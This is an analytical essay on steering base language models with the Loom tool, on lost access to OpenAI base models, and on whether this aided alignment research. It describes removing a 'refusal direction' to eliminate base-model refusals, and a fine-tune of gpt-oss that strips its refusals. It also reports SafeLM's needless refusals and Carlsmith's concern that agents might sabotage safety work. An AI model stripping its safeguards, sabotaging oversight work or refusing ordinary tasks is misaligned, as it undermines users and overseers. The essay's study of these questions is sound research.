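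OpenAI's employees could run such tests at any time. In an online discussion of sycophancy in base models, Leo Gao of OpenAI said he had run the test on GPT-4 base and got 56.7% on 1,000 questions. One reader asked how he could have done this with a model that wasn't public. Another asked whether the figure was an average probability or a share of answers, which someone with access could have checked in minutes.

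### What the programs offered in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's later programs gave researchers cheaper or earlier access to finished models. *Early access for safety testing*, which took applications until 10 January 2025, invited safety and security researchers to try OpenAI's next frontier models before release. OpenAI asked for new evaluations and controlled demonstrations of serious risks, especially from reasoning models, and did not mention base versions. Researchers could use the program to study what an upcoming model might do, but not to separate the effects of pretraining from those of tuning.

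The Researcher Access Program still existed in 2026, on different terms. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*, researchers could apply for up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year and usable on "any of our publicly available models". These included davinci-002, which cost $2 per million tokens, so a full grant would have bought 500 million tokens. Since davinci-002 was shut down in September 2026, the credits have not covered any base model.

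The eligibility rules would also exclude some of the people who did the early work. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* requires applicants to have an active affiliation with a university, another research organisation, or a nonprofit that conducts research. An independent researcher who writes under a pseudonym would have trouble meeting that condition. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year, and successful applicants wait another four to six weeks for their credits.

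A much larger program followed in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* reported that each participant would get a year of access roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro account, including the model GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. It said participants could also invite four collaborators. A year of Pro costs $2,400 at list price, more than twice the largest grant of API credits. OpenAI aimed the program at mathematicians and scientists who want to use AI in their work. It gave them finished models, but not the parameters or training data that researchers who study AI itself had requested.

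OpenAI and Anthropic defend keeping parameters private as a way to prevent misuse. That argument is strongest against letting people download a model, because the developer can't take it back. It applies less directly to janus's access, because the model stayed on OpenAI's servers and the company could monitor how people used it or cut them off. Researchers can use Google's small Gemma base models without a program. But when work depends on the most capable systems, the lack of a suitable program can limit what researchers study, and *Structured Access for Third Party Research* found that researchers dropped some projects for that reason.

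## What did researchers turn to, and did lost access cause the decline?

Researchers could still run Loom without OpenAI by downloading a base model. The version of Loom that socketteer published includes instructions for this, using the base version of Meta's Llama 3 8B as the example. The user runs the model as a server on their own computer and adds it to Loom's list of models. Loom then requests continuations from that server. Loom can also use models hosted by the companies GooseAI and AI21.

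A downloaded model restores most of what the Completions API offered. The user can see the probability of every token in the vocabulary instead of the top five, score any text, and keep the same version indefinitely.

### What a downloaded base model costs to run

The main obstacle is memory. A model needs roughly

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

plus some room for the text it is processing. At 16 bits, each parameter takes 2 bytes. Users can round the parameters to 4 bits, which cuts the memory to a quarter but makes the predictions somewhat worse.

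| Base model | Released | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 810 GB | 203 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

The smallest of these runs on a laptop. Llama 3.1 405B, which has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-3, needs a data centre. At 16 bits per parameter, it needs two typical servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 AI chips that have 80 GB of memory apiece. At 8 bits, it needs one. Renting the chips at an illustrative $3 each per hour would cost $48 an hour for two servers or $24 for one. Hosting companies can charge much less by sharing the hardware among many customers. A newer, browser-based Loom works with any host that copies the format of OpenAI's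 Completions API, although each host accepts slightly different settings.

Retraining the whole model takes far more memory than running it. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so Llama 3.1 405B would need 6.5 terabytes, enough to fill 81 H100s. The training text also takes up memory, which brings the total to about 100 chips in practice. Researchers who want to add a single trait to a large base model usually train a small add-on instead.

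Meta, Google, Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) have all published base versions of at least some of their models. They publish much less about the training text. Arb Research, which surveys technical AI safety every year, wrote in 2025 that Chinese developers mostly release their parameters but not their data. Researchers who download a base model may therefore know little about the text it was trained on.

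### How newer base models differ from GPT-3

GPT-3 learned from text that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Later models' training data may include ChatGPT conversations from the web, and some developers deliberately add instructions and answers to it. These models still learn by predicting the next token, but some of the text they predict is an assistant's replies.

Refusals are one sign of this. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests, formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

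Kissane and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. They averaged a model's activations on harmful instructions and subtracted the average on harmless ones. The result is a "refusal direction", r. To remove it from an activation h, they computed

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The subtraction leaves everything in h except the part that points along r. In the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, this practically eliminated refusals. Adding the direction instead made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Directions taken from the chat versions also worked in these two base models, so tuning had apparently strengthened a mechanism that was already there.

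The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, refused about half of the requests even though it was trained on web pages collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so ChatGPT transcripts can't be the whole explanation. But its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations, and removing the refusal direction did not stop the base model from refusing. Kissane and colleagues caution that LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model, which could account for some of these differences.

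A simpler explanation from the comments was that human assistants also refuse to help with crimes, so a model that predicts an assistant's reply should often predict a refusal. One commenter expected a "henchman" to be much less scrupulous. A further test supports this explanation. Pythia 12B, an older base model trained on a public dataset, refused 13% of the requests in a plain conversation layout. When the prompt included an introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, although some of these replies only claimed that it couldn't understand or do the task.

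These percentages therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model. A Loom user continuing an essay or a story has not asked for an assistant's reply, so they may never see a refusal.

The training text still seems to matter. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 harmful requests to newer base models and found that a Qwen model refused 97.5% of them, a Llama model 47.5% and one of Mistral's Ministral models 29.5%. Alibaba reports that the pretraining data for Qwen2, an earlier model in the series, included instruction data and text generated by previous Qwen models. Google says it filtered unsafe text out of the data for Gemma 2. A commenter on Kissane and colleagues' post first thought that such choices explained the refusals, then withdrew the comment because LLaMA 1 refused too. These data choices probably explain why newer models refuse more fluently, and perhaps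 more often.

Some researchers want base models to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues rewrote harmful web text into 100 billion tokens of safer material, turned harmful prompts into dialogues that end in refusals, and labelled unsafe passages. These changes reduced the success rate of attacks on their models from 38.8% to 8.4%. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) trained models on text containing regular reflections on safety. Attacks on the base model succeeded 2.9% of the time, compared with 9.9% without the reflections.

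Such training can also narrow what a model will write. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that SafeLM, Maini and colleagues' model, refused to write about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare on the grounds that the style was inappropriate, and refused to design a diaper advertisement on the grounds that the product was for children.

Researchers must therefore choose between weak models, such as Pythia and LLaMA 1, whose training data is closer to GPT-3's, and stronger models trained on web data full of assistant text, to which developers may have added more. Some assistant text in the training data may do little harm when researchers steer a model's writing in Loom, if the opening leads elsewhere. It is a more serious problem when they measure the effects of tuning, as Huang and Cai found when OLMo 3's sycophancy jumped during pretraining.

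### Recovering a base model from gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but did not release their base versions. OpenAI trained the models with reinforcement learning and techniques from its most advanced internal systems, according to *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025).

Less than two weeks later Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who also worked at Meta, published an altered copy of the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025), Morris had first tried to get base-like text by prompting, which didn't work. After talking to John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, he guessed that most of what the model had learned in pretraining was still there and that a small change might make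 it accessible again.

He used a low-rank update. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a grid of numbers W. Instead of retraining all of W, this method leaves it fixed and trains two thin grids whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix, it contains 9 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 3,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 3,000, so together they contain only 96,000. Morris applied rank-16 updates to three layers, training about 60 million parameters, or 0.3% of the model. He trained them to predict the next token in about 20,000 web documents. This took four days on eight chips, or 768 chip-hours, which would cost about $2,300 at the illustrative rate used above.

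The altered model continues text without first reasoning step by step, and writes things the original refuses to. It reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried. But it sometimes still answers as a polite chatbot if the prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant.

Morris said he had "recovered the base model's distribution with some error", not that he had recovered the original parameters. Outsiders can't measure that error because only OpenAI has the base model they would need for comparison. It is also hard to tell how much of the new behaviour was recovered and how much came from the web documents. Morris planned to try the method on tuned Qwen models. Alibaba has published base versions of many of those, so that experiment could show how close the method gets to the real base model.

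For Loom, any model that produces varied and coherent text may be good enough. But Morris's version of gpt-oss is a poor control for studying tuning, because it may keep some habits from the tuning that Morris tried to undo. Some early users also thought gpt-oss had learned largely from synthetic text, which would make even its true base model quite unlike GPT-3.

### Pantheon and the move to assistants

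Pantheon, the main new tool to come out of the cyborgism project after 2023, relied mostly on a chat model. Nicholas Kees and Sofia Vanhanen released it in July 2024. *Pantheon Interface* describes how users type their thoughts one at a time and AI characters called daemons respond with comments and questions meant to prompt new ideas.

Each daemon is a series of prompts to a chat model, by default OpenAI's gpt-4o. The model first generates a long list of possible comments, then narrows it down to the best in response to later prompts. Loom users do this choosing themselves, while Pantheon users leave it to the model and spend the session writing down their own thoughts. Kees and Vanhanen call Loom "LLM-centered" because its users have to adapt to the model, and they wanted an interface that required less of the user.

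They had intended to use base models much more. They spent a lot of time writing prompts for base-model characters with interesting personalities, and some of them worked fairly well. But once a character had to respond to a user's notes, which looked nothing like its prompt, the text always collapsed into "chaotic nonsense". It was also hard to invent a document in which a character would plausibly comment on somebody's notes. In the released version, a base model only predicts the user's next thought.

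Limited access to base models may have contributed to this, because Pantheon ran on the user's own OpenAI key and by July 2024 OpenAI sold only weak base models. A stronger model might not have solved the problem, though, since Janus had found GPT-4 base even more sensitive to flaws in a prompt than earlier models.

The switch to a chat model brought back mode collapse, the problem that had led janus to avoid tuned models. One user found many of the comments that the daemons had rejected better than those that appeared. The reply was that the prompts favoured surprising comments because mode collapse otherwise made the daemons repeat themselves. Kees and Vanhanen had tried combining a chat model with a base model that supplied variety, but they expected to move on to other projects.

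Vanhanen later co-founded Mosaic Labs, and her listed interests include new interfaces for language models and using AI to think about one's own thinking. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who had taught the AI Safety Camp team to prompt base models, helped with Pantheon's early design. Janus increasingly studied assistants themselves, particularly the characters of Anthropic's Claude models. This followed naturally from "Simulators", since on that account an assistant is another character a predictor can produce.

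Other researchers took up the same subject. By 2025, Arb Research listed mapping and controlling the personas of language models as a separate research area. It also listed the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model, which requires both the base model and its tuned version. Cyborgism's second purpose, learning how these models behave, had attracted more interest than its first.

### How the yearly surveys listed cyborgism

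The same series of surveys gives a rough measure of the decline. The November 2023 survey listed cyborgism among the methods for getting AI to help with alignment and estimated, with a question mark, that the equivalent of six people were working on it full-time. It named janus and Kees, and the only output it listed was the original statement of the agenda.

A year later, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* repeated most of the entry but replaced the estimate with a question mark. The only output it listed for the year was Pantheon. Neither edition listed a funder. By comparison, the 2024 edition estimated nine people and $6.4 million for Redwood Research's work on controlling untrusted AI systems.

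These surveys probably miss much of this work. Arb Research says it spent only about two hours on each entry in 2025 and concentrated on papers and blog posts, leaving out most of what people put on Discord, Twitter and GitHub. Cyborgism had its own Discord server, and Kees and janus had planned to keep their methods private if the methods began to work too well. A lack of public output is therefore weaker evidence of decline than it would be in most fields, but the surveys show no sign of growth either.

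### The case that lost access was the cause

The timing is consistent with lost access causing the decline. OpenAI closed code-davinci-002 to the public weeks after *Cyborgism* urged alignment researchers to learn Loom through long practice. A reader who wanted to start in April 2023 had to apply to OpenAI, borrow someone's access or go back to the original GPT-3. The people already involved lost less, since the AI Safety Camp team used code-davinci-002 throughout and janus later got GPT-4 base. If the closure harmed the research, it probably did so by keeping newcomers out.

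For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed 12 AI researchers. Seven of them, all based mainly in academia, said a lack of suitable access could determine whether a project went ahead. One said their lab had "just settled on other projects to avoid the limitations".

Downloadable models were not yet a good substitute. One interviewee called the best of them "maybe borderline viable" and said they were still bad enough to limit research. Another gave the example of telling a model that x and y stood for certain words, then continuing the conversation with those letters. GPT-4 could follow this easily, but a large open model struggled, so there was no point in studying how the open model did it.

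Bucknall and Trager also examined 66 AI safety papers, which they collected in April 2023. Of the 37 from companies, 26 used only models that the researchers or their organisation had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers did, and the rest used open models, commercial APIs or a mixture. The count leaves out projects that researchers dropped, because those produced no papers. It also includes just one paper by independent researchers, a group that included many Loom users.

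Eight interviewees complained that they knew too little about how developers had made the models. Bucknall and Trager cite a case that matches janus's mistake about text-davinci-002. They recommend that companies offer a research API with stable versions, access to token probabilities, and families of models that differ in size or amount of fine-tuning. With such an API, OpenAI could have kept supporting most work with Loom and most comparisons with tuned models.

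None of the published interviews concerns cyborgism, so they show that lost access could have stopped the work without showing that it did.

### The case against

Janus's most intensive period of using GPT ended long before OpenAI withdrew any base models. In the appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus says it lasted about six months from the summer of 2020, after which janus turned to "things like communicating with humans" and used GPT only occasionally. OpenAI was adding base models at the time. Janus called the break largely a mistake and planned to immerse themselves again soon.

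Janus later got access to GPT-4 base, a far stronger model than the one the public had lost, but by late 2023 had used it deeply in an open-ended way only twice. If a shortage of good base models had been the main obstacle, the person with the best access should have done much more of this work. OpenAI's terms may explain some of the shortfall, because janus could not yet publish the outputs and so had less reason to produce them, but a lack of time and attention seems to have limited the work more than a lack of access.

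The project was also easily disrupted because it had perhaps six people. Kees was ill, and beginners found the software difficult. *Cyborgism* had warned that its supporters might waste their time on tools that turned out to be mostly useless. These problems would have remained even if code-davinci-002 had stayed available.

Meanwhile, assistants got better at the jobs people wanted done. In 2022, a researcher who wanted ideas from a language model had good reason to learn Loom, since the tuned models were repetitive and not much smarter than base models. By 2024, they could ask gpt-4o. Kees and Vanhanen estimated that using Pantheon continuously cost about $1 an hour, and its users did not have to learn to write openings for a base model. Kees and janus had objected to assistants on the grounds that better ones would bring dangerous agents closer, but a single researcher who avoided them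 would hardly have slowed that down.

### Did the work revive when strong base models returned?

If lost access had been the main cause, the work should have picked up again after July 2024, when anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B. Even before then, at least some Azure customers had a strong base model, code-davinci-002, until Microsoft retired it in June 2024, about five weeks before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

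The tools survived, and programmers were still building versions of Loom in 2026. But there is little sign that the research programme came back. In June 2026, LessWrong's topic page on *Cyborgism* listed 15 posts, four of them less than a year old. Judging by their titles, those four covered personal agents, brain emulation, a method called "autostructures" and a tool for following conversations, and none seems to be about steering base models. The page is a stub and users decide which posts to tag, so relevant ones could easily be missing.

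Research that compares base models with tuned ones did much better, because open models more than replaced what OpenAI withdrew. Karouzos and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Huang and Cai all published such studies in 2026 with models that anyone can download. They had more to work with than OpenAI's customers ever did, including checkpoints from the middle of training.

The contrast suggests that access was not the main reason steering declined, since the same releases were available to both groups. The test is imperfect because a comparison can use a model with 7 billion parameters, whereas people who want good ideas from Loom need the strongest base model they can get, which may cost tens of dollars an hour to run. The new models also came too late for anyone who had read *Cyborgism* in early 2023, found code-davinci-002 closed and moved on to something else. The programme probably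 lost recruits this way when interest in it was highest. But its founders were already turning to other work, and few people seem to have wanted to use strong base models for steering once they were available again.

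## Did human-steered base models speed up alignment research?

Researchers may have lost interest in steering base models because it didn't help them enough. The method could have sped up alignment research by supplying ideas and text, by teaching people how language models work, or by helping them notice odd behaviour early. The evidence that it supplied useful ideas is weak, even in the account of the person who used it most.

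### What janus got from GPT-3

A core claim of *Cyborgism* is that GPT models were already useful for alignment research. Janus is more cautious in an appendix to the essay, writing that GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" because it was too weak and alignment research is hard to contribute to. Janus does say that it had helped a great deal indirectly.

Janus had tried many direct uses of GPT-3, including drafting forum posts from outlines, generating arguments about ideas in the voices of alignment researchers, and writing imaginary comment sections for janus's drafts. GPT-3 was good at inventing elaborate proposals, in the style of Paul Christiano, for training AI with human or AI feedback, but it was not much use for turning ideas into formal mathematics.

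When a collaborator suggested an idea, janus would often reply that GPT had already suggested it days, weeks or months earlier. This became a running joke, though janus says it was basically true. The model could evidently produce ideas that a researcher would take seriously, but some matches would occur by chance. Suppose janus had read 200 suggestions and each had a 1% chance of loosely matching the collaborator's next idea. The chance of at least one match would be 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If nobody pursued an idea until a person proposed it months later, the model had not saved anyone much time.

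The indirect benefits are easier to check because some of them led to dated publications. Janus reports writing in 2020 about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and says the technique was not widely recognised until two years later. A dated copy of that text would show whether janus was early. But janus adds that other heavy users of GPT-3 also knew about the technique, so people seem to have learned it from long use of the model and not from Loom in particular.

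Janus also credits this exploration with the central ideas of "Simulators", though GPT-3 helped little with the writing. The essay appeared in September 2022, and Hubinger and colleagues developed a related view of language models as predictors the following year. These dates are consistent with janus's account but don't prove it. The essay's main argument is about how GPT-3 was trained, and someone could have arrived at it without generating thousands of pages of fiction.

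The best-documented early observation is janus's report of mode collapse, a loss of variety in a tuned model's outputs. Janus got the cause wrong, but researchers have since measured a similar loss in open models. Long experience with base models probably helped janus notice that the tuned model's outputs were strangely similar.

Another of janus's examples is weaker. Characters in GPT-3's stories kept working out that something was generating their world, which janus calls emergent situational awareness. But janus says the most striking of these stories could not have arisen without janus choosing among the branches, so it is little evidence of how often a base model would write such things without that selection.

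Janus expected practice with GPT-3 to help when stronger models arrived. This was only partly true with GPT-4 base, which janus found useful for early conceptual work but sometimes couldn't steer by selection alone.

### What the 2023 trainees produced

The AI Safety Camp team's six projects produced more tools than research findings.

| Project | Result |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | A web app that simulated the Alignment Forum, so that users could see what comments a draft might attract |
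| Cyberduck | A plugin for the note-taking program Obsidian that asked the user questions and retrieved related alignment texts |
| Text search | A method for guiding GPT's text towards a chosen goal by comparing meanings |
| Model blending | An experiment in giving a large model the benefits of fine-tuning a small one |
| Writing with GPT | Posts on how to practise cyborgism and on using it for philosophy |
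| Collective identity | A post for an alignment contest |

*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 1)*, published by ukc10014 in June 2023, is the fullest account of using a base model on a research question. Ukc10014 set out to write a response to Christiano's 2018 essay about whether an AI that does not share human values might still be a good successor to humanity. They used code-davinci-002 to find questions and lines of thought, then pursued them with ChatGPT running GPT-4.

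The base model first continued the discussion in Christiano's voice. Many of its replies were short and clearly reasoned, but they sometimes became repetitive or sounded like parody. Ukc10014 then had it simulate a panel that included the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit and writers from more distant fields, such as Donna Haraway. The model also suggested other thinkers to consult. It invented some sources, including an author called "Genersurzenko, V.", although the views it attributed to them seemed reasonable.

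The trees were wide and shallow. In a deep tree, the original question dropped out of the model's context and the text drifted off topic or turned into a rant. That is a serious limit for philosophy, where a long argument has to stay consistent.

GPT-4 broke the essay into as many as 100 questions, then split those into smaller ones. Many were useful, but none was especially surprising after what the base model had produced. GPT-4 was better at clarifying points that Christiano had left vague. It also summarised two of Parfit's books, though ukc10014 didn't know them well enough to judge the summaries. It rarely challenged an argument, and neither model was much help in planning one.

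Ukc10014 concluded that base models are good for generating ideas and surveying an unfamiliar subject. But the person still had to do most of the reasoning, and it wasn't clear whether the models reduced a researcher's workload, increased confusion, or both. Ukc10014 described the post as "not a rigorous or quantified study".

Much of the work was reading the model's output. If a fraction p of passages contains a useful idea and each passage takes t minutes to read and check, finding a useful idea takes t/p minutes on average. At three minutes a passage and one useful passage in 20, that is an hour. The model saves time only if the researcher would have needed more than an hour to find an equally good idea alone. Someone new to a subject might well need longer, but is also worse at telling which passages are good.

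The posts drew little response from established alignment researchers. On the Alignment Forum, the original essay in the *Cyborgism* sequence has 20 comments, while the four later posts from the camp's work still had none two years after they appeared. These counts understate the discussion because readers also commented on LessWrong.

MATS gave cyborgism a larger platform that summer. According to Rocket and colleagues, its five new mentors included janus and Kees, and its workshops included "Exploring base models with Loom". MATS chose mentors partly for the "exploration value" of their ideas, and one organiser called cyborgism an emerging research agenda.

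The retrospective does not list research outputs by mentor, so it can't show what the cyborgism scholars produced. Its survey results cover all the subjects together. For example, all 17 scholars who answered an optional question said they would have spent the summer less usefully without MATS. Their answers compare the program with their other plans and don't measure whether Loom was better than other ways of doing research. One relevant project did come out of MATS, the one on what language models can infer about an essay's author.

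### The trial that would be needed

None of these accounts compares Loom users with people who did the same work another way. A useful trial would give alignment researchers the same open problems and the same number of hours. One group would use a base model in Loom, a second would use an assistant model in an ordinary chat window, and a third would work without a language model. A fourth group should use an assistant model in Loom, because otherwise a difference between the first two groups could come from either the interface or the model.

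The Loom users would need weeks of practice, since the method depends on skill, and the other groups should get equal time to practise their own methods. Judges would score each proposal for originality and soundness without knowing which method had produced it. They should reassess it a year later, because an idea can impress people at first and then fail.

Such a trial would be large for this field. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

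n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people, where d is the difference in average scores divided by the standard deviation. A moderate effect, with d at 0.5, requires 63 people per group, or 252 in all. MATS had 60 scholars that summer across every subject.

The study would need fewer people if each person tried every method in random order, on a different problem each time. If people's scores under two methods had a correlation of 0.6, about 26 people would be enough for each comparison. But this design can't measure the indirect benefits that janus valued most, because if using a base model changes how someone thinks about language models, the effect will carry over to the next method they try.

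Testing those benefits would require separate groups and different tasks. Researchers could give half the participants practice with base models, then ask everyone to predict how an unfamiliar model will respond to a set of prompts. They could also plant an odd behaviour in a model and time how long each group takes to find it. Janus's claim that cyborgs are "the most powerful human overseers" implies that the group with base-model practice would do better on both tasks. Researchers could run these tests with open-weight base models, without OpenAI's help.

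### Demski's case for collaboration over autonomy

By 2024, the complaint that language models were of little use for alignment research extended to assistants. In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Demski (2024) reported that assistants helped with programming but produced "garbage" on the mathematical philosophy he worked on. This worried him because it suggested that they were speeding up capabilities research more than safety research. He had mostly used versions of Claude older than Claude 3, and said he had no systematic experiments to report.

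Demski found the gap puzzling, since both activities turn ordinary-language descriptions into formal ones. People he asked suggested that philosophy is harder or that the models had seen less of it. He thought both explanations might be partly right, and also blamed the assistants' habit of agreeing with him and repeating his points. Errors in code are also easier to correct, since a user can keep pointing out problems until the program works.

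Like Kees and janus, Demski objected to the industry's preference for autonomous AI. He compared assistants to a nervous intern who rushes off to write a report before hearing the full request. When his brother told Bing's chatbot that he was thinking of making a role-playing game, it listed generic advice, even though he already had a specific game in mind. Demski thought companies favoured autonomy because it is easier to train, imagine and sell to managers.

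Demski proposed pairing safety researchers with engineers who would build tools for them. The researchers would mark specific faults in a model's answers, and the engineers would use those corrections to improve the model. Kees and janus wanted to leave the base model as it was and train its users instead. Demski wanted experts to train the model too, but he agreed that the person should stay in charge. He also wanted the researchers to have their own approach to alignment, because a plan to use AI to speed up alignment research is empty if that research consists only of making the AI more useful.

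One respondent pointed out that much safety research is ordinary machine learning and mathematics, where assistants were already more helpful. This weakens Demski's worry about the field as a whole, but not his complaint about the conceptual work that cyborgism was also meant to speed up.

Another commenter suggested pasting an alignment paper into a base model to see how it continued. Someone replied that a similar test, writing the opening of a paper one wanted to read, had produced a continuation that was not good enough to be interesting. This is one anecdote, and a Loom user would have generated many continuations before giving up. A third commenter had no success with long conversations, but got good results by asking one question and regenerating the answer several times. This is close to how janus used the retry button, except that the commenter was using a finished assistant.

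The most important objection was that a collaborative model might help everyone equally, while more people work on capabilities than on safety. Demski shared this worry, so he wanted tools aimed at safety research. Suppose solving alignment would take ten years at the current pace and building a dangerous AI would take eight. A tool that doubles the speed of both cuts these to five and four years, so the dangerous AI still comes first. To reverse the order, the tool must speed up alignment research more than 1.25 times as much as capabilities research. A trial of Loom would have to test capabilities researchers as well to show whether it does this, even if it found a large benefit.

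### What research agents can now do

Agents have a much better record of direct usefulness than steered base models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 23% of their assigned research tasks without help in March and 46% in October, counting tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

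These figures measure completed tasks, not time saved. Suppose a researcher spends a fifth of a task's usual time checking the agent's result, and redoes the task from scratch if the agent failed. At October's failure rate of 54%, the work would take an average of 0.2 + 0.54 = 0.74 of the usual time, making the researcher about 1.35 times as fast. At March's rate, it would take 0.97 of the usual time, almost no gain. If checking takes less time, as it often does for code, the benefit is larger.

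The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some used as much as $23,000. Nobody spent anything like that on cyborgism. The agents are also far newer than GPT-3 or code-davinci-002, so their success doesn't show how well a person would do with the best base model of 2026. OpenAI's tasks come from its own AI research, while much of the work janus hoped to speed up was conceptual and had no clear test of success.

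The growing usefulness of agents would not have surprised Kees and janus, who objected because they expected agents to become more dangerous at the same time. OpenAI's own chief scientist, Pachocki, has drawn attention to that danger. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he warned that faster progress was creating new risks, and called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

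Agents might still be worth using to solve alignment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for trying extremely hard to use AI labour this way, and his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* examines how the attempt could fail. *AI for AI safety*, another of his essays, names three main worries: that people will fail to get good safety work out of AI systems or to recognise it, that the systems will sabotage safety work in particular, and that they will have dangerous opportunities to go rogue. A completion rate doesn't rule out any of these. For example, an agent that sabotaged only safety work could do just as well on OpenAI's other research tasks.

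Loom users also have trouble recognising good work, since they keep whatever looks right to them. But a predictor without goals would have no reason to exploit their mistakes, as an agent with its own goals might. This advantage depends on whether base models are such predictors.

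## How well do untuned predictors do on measured tasks, and are they non-agentic?

Researchhave scored base models on predicting experimental results, producing varied output, labelling data and solving mathematics problems. A base model outputs only probabilities, so each test also needs a way to turn them into an answer, such as a prompt, a scoring rule or a search procedure. That added component supplies the goal, and a good score is partly due to it.

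### Predicting the results of experiments

BrainBench, a neuroscience test from 2024, was an early success for untuned models. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took abstracts from recent papers and wrote a second version of each, changing the results but keeping the text coherent. The task was to pick the real abstract. For the models, a scoring rule selected the version with the lower perplexity, meaning the one whose words the model predicted better.

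Luo and colleagues tested language models and 171 neuroscientists on a task where guessing would score 50%. The models averaged 81.4% and the neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, or 66.2% when counting only the people with the most expertise on each question. Untuned models did better than their chat versions, and the researchers suspect that tuning for conversation gets in the way of scientific inference.

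Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the result. The models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, and a check that compares perplexity with how well ordinary software can compress a text found no sign of memorisation. The models also did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they must have been using the background and methods. But scientists write an abstract's background after they know the result, so it may contain hints. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench, so what the models learned probably wasn't a neuroscientist's way of reasoning.

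The correlation in question difficulty was 0.15 between a model and the experts, and 0.75 between one model and another. A person and a model could therefore correct each other's mistakes, which is the idea behind *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. If their errors are independent, one simple way to combine their judgments is to add their log odds. For example, if an expert is 90% sure of version A and a model gives 70% to version B, the combined log odds for A are 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35, which is a probability of 79%.

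Results were worse on a harder test, *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which has 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Some questions require a number or a written explanation. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and experts scored about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they thought nobody could predict without running the experiment to about 80% on outcomes they thought highly predictable. The models' accuracy was about 20% regardless of how predictable they rated the outcome.

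On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more likely to be right when the gap in perplexity was bigger. The difference could come from tuning, since the SciPredict models included finished products such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It could also come from the harder questions, or from asking models to state their confidence instead of measuring it. Sehwag and colleagues chose stated confidence partly because commercial APIs typically don't return log probabilities. Scoring base models on the multiple-choice questions would help separate these explanations.

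### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In this comparison, the prompt supplied the goal.

They first asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The tuned models produced 7 far too often. Their chi-squared statistics, which measure distance from an even spread, were roughly ten times the base model's or more. The base model also favoured 7 slightly, so tuning probably exaggerated an existing bias.

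Three of the four tuned 70B models did better than the base model when asked for ten numbers in a row, with chi-squared values of 18 to 23 against 29. But they did this by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from 11 numbers contain on average

10 − 11 × (1 − (10/11)¹⁰) ≈ 3.2

repeats, and only about one sequence in 650 contains none. The base model's sequences most often had three repeats, while every tuned model's most often had none.

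West and Potts also had the models play rock paper scissors and a version of hide and seek. The opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities before each move and chose the best reply, so the model could limit its losses only by being unpredictable. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Player (70B models) | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
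| Evenly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, instruction tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, fully tuned | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model beat all the tuned models, but choosing uniformly at random would have beaten the base model. These games reward spread-out probabilities, so the result is weak evidence about whether a base model can pursue a win.

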